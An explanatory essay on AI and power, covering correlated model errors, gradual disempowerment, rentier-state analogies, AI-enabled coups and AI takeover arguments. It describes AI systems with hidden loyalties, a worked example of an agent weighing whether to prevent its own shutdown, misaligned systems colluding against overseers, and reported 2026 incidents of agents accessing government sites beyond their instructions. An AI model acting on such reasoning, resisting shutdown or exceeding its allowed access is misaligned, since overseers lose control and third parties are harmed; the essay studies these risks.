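Forecasting provides another test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result. Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for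 human forecasters.

A correlation like this can be turned into an effective number of deciders. Suppose N deciders each make an estimate, their errors are equally large, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Then

effective number of deciders = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the actual number of deciders. The formula comes from averaging their estimates. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average has an error variance of σ²/N when the errors are independent and σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N when they have correlation ρ. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give an equally accurate average.

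At ρ = 0.77, 1,000 deciders count as 1,000 / 770, or about 1.3. Adding more can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.3. Three deciders count as 1.18, slightly below the 1.3 that Spiro gives for three models.

The same formula applies to people. At ρ = 0.2, in the middle of the human range, 1,000 forecasters count as only five. Replacing them with models would reduce the effective number from five to 1.3, a much smaller loss than a fall from 1,000.

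The 0.77 figure also exaggerates how alike the models' judgment is. If two people forecast coin flips and both say 50 percent every time, their errors are identical, although neither has misjudged the odds. Some of the correlation between the models comes from events that would have surprised anyone. The comparison with people is also shaky because the human figures don't come from the same 568 questions.

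The formula also treats people as if they merely passed on a model's answer. Suppose 1,000 people each give equal weight to a model's estimate and their own, the two are equally accurate, and people's own errors are independent. The correlation between two people's final estimates is then 0.385 instead of 0.77, and the effective number doubles to 2.6. If they give the model only 20 percent of the weight, the effective number rises to about 22. The true effective numbers would be lower, because people with the same training and culture make some of the same mistakes.

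The formula also describes averages, and institutions rarely average their consequential decisions with one another. Ten employers, for example, don't pool their opinions of an applicant. For separate decisions like these, the effective number roughly indicates how closely the outcomes move together, but it doesn't give the chance that one person is refused everywhere.

Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

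Metaculus forecasters were also unlikely to copy AI, since their combined predictions had about half the average squared error of the best of the three models. All three models are now old, and forecasters have more reason to defer to a model that predicts better than they do.

### Different models, different answers

Some researchers have the opposite worry, that when models differ, whether an application succeeds can depend on which decider the applicant happened to pick. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. Two lenders' models might each be right about 80 percent of applicants but wrongly refuse different people. An applicant wrongly refused by one lender would then have a second chance with the other.

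*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested both ideas on 50 language models, using six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but people were rarely excluded everywhere with no recourse. Changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's predictions.

That fits the pymetrics data better than it might seem to. None of the 939 applicants in the sample would have been rejected under all 495 models, but real applicants were assessed by only a few of them, so variety across the market helps people only to the extent that they can keep applying.

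Researchers disagree about whether users can restore variety themselves. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that models produced a much narrower range of answers than their training data contained. For example, the models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers. Changing the prompts or the randomness of the output wasn't enough to fix this, and alignment training is probably the cause.

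Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to one question will look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but better prompting reliably made the answers more varied.

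Giving models different information may vary their answers more than rewording the request does. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that nearly all the models it tested made less varied claims than a basic web search turned up. Letting the models look up documents increased the variety, though the gain differed across cultures. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones, and newer models tended to produce more than older ones.

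Training a separate model for each customer doesn't guarantee independent decisions either. pymetrics built each client's model from the game results of that client's own employees, but the models' rejections still overlapped more than expected by chance.

Most research on prompts measures variety in what models write, which is only loosely related to variety in what they decide. For example, ten rejection letters can be worded differently and all convey the same decision. If rewording a prompt does turn a rejection into an offer, the applicant gains a second chance for a reason unrelated to the job.

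### Values that don't average out

Combining many people's judgments reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If 1,000 forecasters each had an upward bias of 10 points and otherwise independent errors, their average forecast would still be about 10 points too high. The effective number of deciders would not reflect this bias, because an error that is the same on every question does not affect correlations.

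Forecasters can discover such a bias when their predictions turn out wrong, but no later event can show that advice about how to live put too much weight on money. Suppose a million people ask whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay near their ageing parents. Friends and relatives would give different advice, so much of their influence would cancel out. If one widely used model made each person 2 percentage points more likely to move, about 20,000 more people would move. Each of them would have made the decision personally, unable to tell that the model had changed it.

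Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that users import values in this way without choosing them, because a model's values come from its training and its developer's design decisions. They cite research that found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models, and trials in which models changed people's stated opinions at least as effectively as humans did. But there is little direct evidence of how much these leanings affect what people do. People may ignore the advice, phrase their questions differently, or use models that adapt to their own values. Human advisers can share a slant too, as when a generation of doctors learns from the same textbook.

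Doctors' slants change slowly, however, and no one can change them all at once, whereas a developer can change a model's slant for all its users with one update. If executives choose the new slant, they gain some influence over millions of decisions that formally belong to other people. If the new slant is an accident of training, those decisions still shift together, but without anyone directing them.

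A slant could also become harder to detect over time. Developers train new models partly on records of what people write and do, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that earlier models will have influenced some of that behaviour. Although developers can filter out machine-written text, they can't remove a model's influence from people's decisions, so there may eventually be no record of what people would have chosen without the advice.

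## Loss of bargaining power when human work is no longer needed

People have some power even over decisions they don't make. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders, and a company that treats its staff badly can lose them to a rival. If AI systems or a few executives made most consequential decisions, they would still have to satisfy anyone whose work they needed. If they stopped needing that work, people could lose their influence step by step, a process called gradual disempowerment. The term here refers to whole societies, unlike the disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in individual chats.

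### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want. People control them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit control, because institutions can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

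About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. Companies mostly pay people to make things that other people want and can buy with their own wages. States need workers to tax and soldiers to defend them, which has given governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Ideas also need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins the community that believes in it tends to disappear with that community.

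The rest of the argument is that if AI takes over human work, institutions will need people less and so have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to make them do so. AI systems may also be more effective than human staff at pursuing whatever an institution rewards, including things that are bad for people. Losing influence in one area then leads to losing it in others, because money can buy political influence and governments can shape what people believe. If this goes far enough, people can no longer control resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to get what they need to live.

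### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country gets 80 percent of its tax revenue from people's wages and spending. Its government spends $1 billion training nurses and engineers, which raises their combined lifetime earnings by $5 billion. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $1.5 billion, so even a finance minister who didn't care about the trainees would approve the program.

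AI then takes over most of the work, and taxes on AI companies' profits grow until people supply only 10 percent of government revenue. The same training now raises earnings by just $500 million, of which the government gets back $150 million. The government may still pay for the training because voters want it, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

Citizens would also have less leverage if the government refused their demands. If half the population stopped working and spending in protest, the government would have lost 40 percent of its revenue before AI replaced human work, but only 5 percent afterward. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't safely mistreat the population from which its police and soldiers come, because they might overthrow it or let others do so, and that individual officers can refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both protections,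 and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. These changes would also make an AI-enabled coup easier, but citizens could lose power without one. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI systems to propose laws, draft them and explain what the existing ones mean. Parliament would then lose much of its real authority, even though its formal authority stayed the same.

Meanwhile, AI companies gain influence as they come to pay most of the taxes. Suppose a law to protect human jobs would cut their profits, and the tax they pay, by a fifth. If they supply 90 percent of government revenue, the law would reduce that revenue by 18 percent, before counting any tax from the jobs it saves. The same law would have reduced revenue by only 1 percent when they supplied 5 percent. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and on persuading the public, as the tobacco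 industry did for decades. Persuading people may become cheaper if they get most of their news and advice from AI products.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income might keep people prosperous, but argue that it would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government they no longer funded, which would give it a hold over them that it never had before. In the worst case they describe, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

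People in this country could lose their bargaining power without any AI system seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its user asked, while ministers, executives and customers made choices that seemed sensible at the time.

The argument also leaves open who would end up in control. If the owners of the AI companies could get a law changed by threatening to stop investing, decisions would be concentrated among a few people. But the owners might be under competitive pressure themselves. An owner who insisted on understanding each decision could lose the market to one who didn't, and that would be the only effect. In that case nobody could alter the direction of the economy just by changing their mind. Kulveit and colleagues give more attention to this second outcome, in which people as a whole lose influence to AI systems.

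### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) are more concerned with the owners. They expect governments and companies that can replace workers with AI to lose their incentive to invest in people, and they expect humans to control those institutions at least for a while. They draw an analogy to the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Economists and political scientists have long argued that such states suffer from a "resource curse" that leaves their people poorer and less free than people in countries with more varied economies.

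According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine propose treating it as a warning sign that the curse has begun if governments in rich countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as these states depend on oil.

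A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well prefer human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them.

They also expect AI to be worse than oil for people's bargaining power. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries and serve in the army, and AI combined with robotics might replace them too.

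The "resource curse" has not affected all oil states equally. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make rulers much less afraid of revolts.

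Norway avoided the curse altogether. It had been a stable democracy with capable officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some since 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. They argued that earlier studies had compared oil states with quite different countries, and that many of the oil states would have been autocracies anyway. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the same data do show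 oil wealth hindering democracy after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so governments had much less oil money to spend.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. Most governments have no leading AI company to tax, so automation could shrink their revenue from taxes on wages without replacing it. Such a government would be poor and might depend on foreign companies, which is a different danger from no longer needing its citizens.

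The oil evidence therefore supports a warning about autocracies and weak democracies but gives some reassurance about strong democracies. To extend the warning to a country like Norway, Drago and Laine have to rely on what AI could do that oil can't, above all replacing the officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate, and no existing rentier state offers evidence about that.

### Whether employers need fewer people

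The first step of the argument, a falling need for human labour, is easier to test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for many US employers. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or do.

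Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

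It isn't certain that AI caused this. More exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) criticized the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study, which put the decline at 16 percent, as flawed. In the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to one rival explanation, rising interest rates, by pointing out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They still present their findings as descriptive, not as proof of cause.

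The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, combined official records of hiring and departures since 2019 with a survey of how firms use AI. In the occupations most exposed to AI, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28 percent lower in March 2026 than in November 2022, compared with 7.5 percent lower in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. This meant about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But permanent contracts also ended less often, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total number of employees.

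The Canadian evidence is weaker. Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada reported in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. Growth was slower for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, and slower for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with one, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Language models are best at the office work that graduates do, so if AI were the main cause, one would expect slower growth among graduates instead.

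A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but it was describing a change since 2019, which began before ChatGPT.

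These results suggest that some employers need fewer new young workers but still need people in general about as much as before. They are weaker evidence about bargaining power. A threat to resign works only if the worker has somewhere else to go, so the fall in departures in France might mean that young staff feel less able to leave. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI exposure had affected employment and not basic pay, and lost bargaining power ought to show up in basic pay.

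Healthy employment is also a poor test of the long-term argument, because wages could rise for years before they collapsed. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI learns to do nine of them at almost no cost. A worker can now spend all day on the tenth and finish ten times as many jobs, so an hour of work may be worth more than before. Once AI learns the tenth task, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than the AI costs. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse in this way. They prefer to track labour's share of GDP, the share that goes to AI, and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems. A steady fall in labour's share would be much better evidence for their view than a difficult job market for graduates.

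### What the public can still block

For now, the public can stop AI companies from doing some of what they want, sometimes without withholding work. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, so neighbours have a chance to object. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, reported in 2025 that such opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Delays cost money, but a developer that one town turns away can often build in another, so the totals overstate how much computing power residents kept from being built.

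National elections may also matter. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, just after the US midterms, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). They were also worried about financing and returns on AI spending, so the fall doesn't measure voters' influence. But it suggests that investors thought an election could still change AI companies' plans.

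AI investors and executives also spend money to influence politics. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to become political power in this way. The group supports candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show whether its spending worked.

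### Rights that don't depend on work

The argument depends mostly on the premises that AI will do nearly all the work institutions need and that law and elections couldn't protect people once it did.

The loss of bargaining power depends on AI doing nearly all work, because a small group of essential workers can have a great deal of power. If AI did 95 percent of the work but the power grid still needed human technicians, a strike by those technicians could stop everything else. They would have more bargaining power than before, although everyone whose work was no longer needed would have less. For people as a whole to lose bargaining power, AI would therefore have to replace them in physical and security work as well as in offices, but most of the labour-market evidence concerns offices.

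History gives reasons to doubt that being needed is what protects people. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments are afraid to cut their benefits. The ability to vote, organise or leave seems to matter at least as much as being useful. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that those workers also vote and expect to retire one day. No country has had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed.

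If everybody held shares in the AI companies, profits would replace wages, and shareholders could dismiss a board that ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership, but they expect the decisions to become too fast and complicated for people to oversee. Yet shareholders already can't follow most of what a large company does, and they keep control as long as they can judge the results and find someone else to run it. A more practical difficulty is that the richest tenth of American households own close to 90 percent of the shares that households hold, so existing property rights would mainly protect a minority.

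Voters could spread that ownership, or tax it and share the proceeds. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI to pay for a generous basic income would fall behind rivals that didn't. Countries have competed for investment in similar ways for decades, and OECD countries still spend about a fifth of their GDP on social programmes. This competition could become harsher if AI companies can move more easily than factories, or if governments see AI spending as a matter of military survival.

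Another objection is that aligned AI could strengthen everyone. A person with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could understand a tax bill, spot a misleading campaign and find a million others with the same complaint. Kulveit and colleagues respond that society can drift away from what people want even if each system is aligned with its user. A company's adviser might correctly tell it to replace its staff, and a worker's adviser could do little about that. If a machine does the work for $3 an hour, even the best negotiator can't get the worker $20. Good advice is much more useful to people as voters, so the strength of this objection depends on how much power voting gives them.

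Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario treats people as passive. He argues that its feedback loops only ever make matters worse, and that they leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have repeatedly redirected technologies in the past. In his view, the expectation of powerful AI may cause upheaval before the technology itself does. In a 2025 survey cited in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), 62 percent of French people already thought that AI put jobs at risk.

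The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check. They argue that people would try to protect their economic position through politics, while companies with growing profits would also use politics to weaken those protections. But they show only that this could happen and don't estimate which side would be stronger. Resistance might also backfire, since a government facing mass unrest would have a reason to automate its police sooner. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning one that is severe but unlikely.

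Whether resistance works could depend on how quickly AI takes over work. If AI took over most work across 20 years, Americans would vote in about ten congressional elections during that time, compared with one or two if it took three years. In the early elections of the slower transition, most of them would still have jobs and could strike. Their leverage would be greatest at the start, when figures like those from ADP would still leave it unclear whether AI was replacing workers.

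## Deliberate seizure of control by a small group or by an AI system

Most writing on AI risk describes a scenario in which AI systems fairly suddenly outmanoeuvre people and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with a scenario in which people could lose their influence slowly, without anybody setting out to take it. In another version of a sudden takeover, a few people use obedient AI systems to take power from everyone else. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people to cooperate, and both versions of a sudden takeover depend on AI removing that need.

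### Why coups need so many people

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end it, less than three hours after the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had succeeded partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon had formal authority over the armed forces but not enough real authority to stop the vote.

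Plotters need people who will keep the secret. If 30 people know about a planned coup and each has a 5 percent chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does is 79 percent. With three people, it is 14 percent.

They also need officers to join, and each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. The forum post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* notes that researchers therefore model coups as coordination games. Suppose an officer gains 10 units from joining a coup that succeeds, loses 50 from joining one that fails, and gets nothing for staying out. Joining is worthwhile only if the coup has more than an 83 percent chance of success. If officers expect their colleagues to stay loyal, they stay loyal too, and the coup fails. This helps explain why mature democracies hardly ever have coups. Where officers are less sure of their colleagues'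 loyalty, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power, because the rest of the army didn't intervene.

Governing after a coup takes even more people. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A workforce that large can strike, leak information or quit.

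AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove most of these difficulties. They would also replace many separate decisions with one. If a president gives an illegal order to 100,000 soldiers, each has to decide whether to obey. If the president gives it to 100,000 robots that all run the same model, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the choice of how to train that model would be one of the most consequential decisions a country made. Training it to reliably refuse illegal orders could make coups harder than they are now, since plotters would have no wavering officers to win over, but training it to obey them would remove the check that soldiers' ability to refuse now provides.

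### Three ways AI could serve a small group

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The systems of April 2025 were far less capable than this.

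AI systems could become loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so they can reasonably ask for military AI to obey their orders. Developers might train a system to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which takes priority. A war would add pressure to deploy it quickly. Forethought doesn't expect blind loyalty by default, because military and government systems would attract a lot of scrutiny. But better behaviour is hard to specify. A system that refuses orders too readily is useless in battle, but if it lets its operator decide what is legal, it can't act as a check on that operator. In a constitutional crisis, even judges may disagree about which orders are legal.

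An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks that person would most likely be the head of an AI company. Today, they would need help from skilled engineers, any of whom could expose the plan. That protection would disappear if AI systems did most of the development work, and a compromised system could then help build its successors. Researchers have trained experimental models to hide their aims, but Forethought described their deception as basic and easy to discover. Whether it stays easy to discover depends partly on whether auditors have tools as good as the developer's.

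Exclusive access would matter most if one developer got well ahead, for example because AI was speeding up its research. Its leaders could then have far better strategic advice and cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop them, even if no army had yet deployed AI. Many employees now use new models before the public does, but fewer might have access in the future. Security rules could restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few people, and executives might be able to exempt themselves from those rules. AI could also replace the researchers who now need access for their work. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do.

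Some of that narrowing would come from efforts to make AI safer. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that restricting access lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. Publishing everything would give criminals the same capabilities, so his objection better supports giving access to several independent institutions than to everyone.

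The three factors also reinforce one another. For example, a company leader with exclusive access to the best models could more easily hide an AI system's loyalties from auditors, and a president could use such a model's advice to get loyal systems into the army.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that no one else would respond. Generals, judges, rival companies and foreign governments would all have AI of their own and strong reasons to resist. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. This could help against a leader who dismantles a democracy gradually and needs voters to believe the official account, but it would be little use against an army of obedient robots. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that processes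 more gradual than a coup could also give a small elite control over the world's political and economic decisions.

### An estimate of 23 percent

Seizing one government is different from controlling the future, because no single institution now makes all the important decisions. Forethought is concerned that rapid progress in AI could let one country dominate the rest, so that whoever staged a coup there could then control the others.

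In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimated a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 60 percent chance of being solved if it did, would put the chance of all three events at 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11 percent.

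Heads of government account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimate. The likeliest route is that an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or that the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by a company leader add up to about 8 percent. nonplus rates these lower mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and block it.

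These figures are judgments. nonplus combined gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, about narrower questions. Breaking a question into parts can expose contradictions and show which assumptions matter most, but it doesn't add evidence. Suppose a route to power has five steps. If each step has a 60 percent chance of succeeding, the whole route has an 8 percent chance, and at 70 percent per step it has a 17 percent chance. Nobody can reliably tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent one for events that have never happened, yet the difference doubles the result. nonplus gives wide ranges for this reason.

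Recent events give mixed evidence on whether governments can see what AI companies are doing. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The White House then set up a task force with six leading developers, and the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry create its own regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). A government that relies on companies to inspect themselves still has the means to stop one of them, but it might not learn in time that it needs to.

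Closer cooperation could also make it easier for a head of government to conspire with a company, although a joint task force is not in itself a conspiracy. Companies can also act as a check on governments. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute that Stead and Hobbs call "a warning shot" for how the risk of concentrated power will develop. But a company can restrain a government by refusing to supply it only if the government can't get a nearly equivalent model elsewhere.

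### How an AI system might take control for itself

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any other goal. Philosophers call them instrumental goals. This is the usual argument that an AI system might seize power, and it doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious.

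Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a task worth 100 points, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90. Now suppose it could try to prevent the shutdown, but would score nothing if people caught it. Trying would raise its expected score whenever the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent.

Now suppose training has also given the agent an aversion to disobedience worth 15 points. Preventing the shutdown is then never worthwhile, because the agent can gain at most 10 points by doing so. So a fairly weak preference for obedience is enough when the agent's task is limited. But an aversion worth 15 points would hardly matter if the agent had an open-ended goal, such as making a company as valuable as possible, and could gain 1,000 points by taking control of the company's rivals and regulators.

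In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the premises of the argument and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power (65 percent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
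- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
- The result is that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power (40 percent).
- This is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent, or about 10 percent if the first two premises are treated as certain. Carlsmith later raised the 5 percent estimate to more than 10 percent. *Well, That Sounds Bad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Like the 23 percent for a small group of people, these estimates are personal judgments. Ranking them against that figure would be a mistake, because the 23 percent assumes that people solve alignment,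 while an AI takeover generally requires that they don't.

The premise about misalignment depends on how developers train AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that training could easily create incentives to undermine human control. For example, a system rewarded in training for getting high ratings from people could in principle score even better by gaining control of the ratings.

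#### Do AI systems have unified goals?

Current models may not have the kind of goal that the argument depends on. Copies of a model work on millions of unrelated tasks, and a copy drafting a will has no obvious stake in what another copy does to a website. Each copy's goals depend largely on its instructions.

The main reply is that companies want agents that can pursue long projects and overcome obstacles, so they will train for persistence. All copies of a model also share its training, so an unwanted tendency in one is probably present in the others. But the copies wouldn't necessarily have a shared plan, and to take over anything large they would have to coordinate over a long period, which would give people a chance to notice.

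#### Would rival systems stop it?

Other AI systems could protect people from one that tried to take control. Cotra compares this to police using cars to catch criminals who have cars, and notes that the leading developers' models are close in ability. But she warns that this protection could fail because developers will probably train their systems in broadly similar ways, so several could be misaligned at once. Misaligned systems running rival militaries might then cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

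AI systems that plotted together would face the same risk as human plotters, that any of them could report the others. People could reward systems for reporting plots, or stage fake plots to test them. Copies of a single model would find it easier to cooperate because they tend to respond alike. Rival systems therefore offer the best protection when they are least similar, but the research on correlated errors suggests that leading models may be more alike than people would expect from their different brand names.

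#### Wouldn't it still need people?

AI depends on people to produce and maintain its chips and electricity supply. A system that lost the cooperation of all those people would soon stop working, and it could not replace a failed electrical transformer.

But a system could keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as human rulers do. It might also need them less over time. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The robots would still need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Dependence on human workers is a strong reason to doubt that any 2026 system could hold power by itself, but that reason will weaken as machines take over more physical work. The same change would make a human dictator less dependent on workers.

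### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had done things nobody asked them to do. Anthropic judged the impact of its models' unintended actions on real websites to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

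OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The company did not notice at the time, according to Görgen. In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

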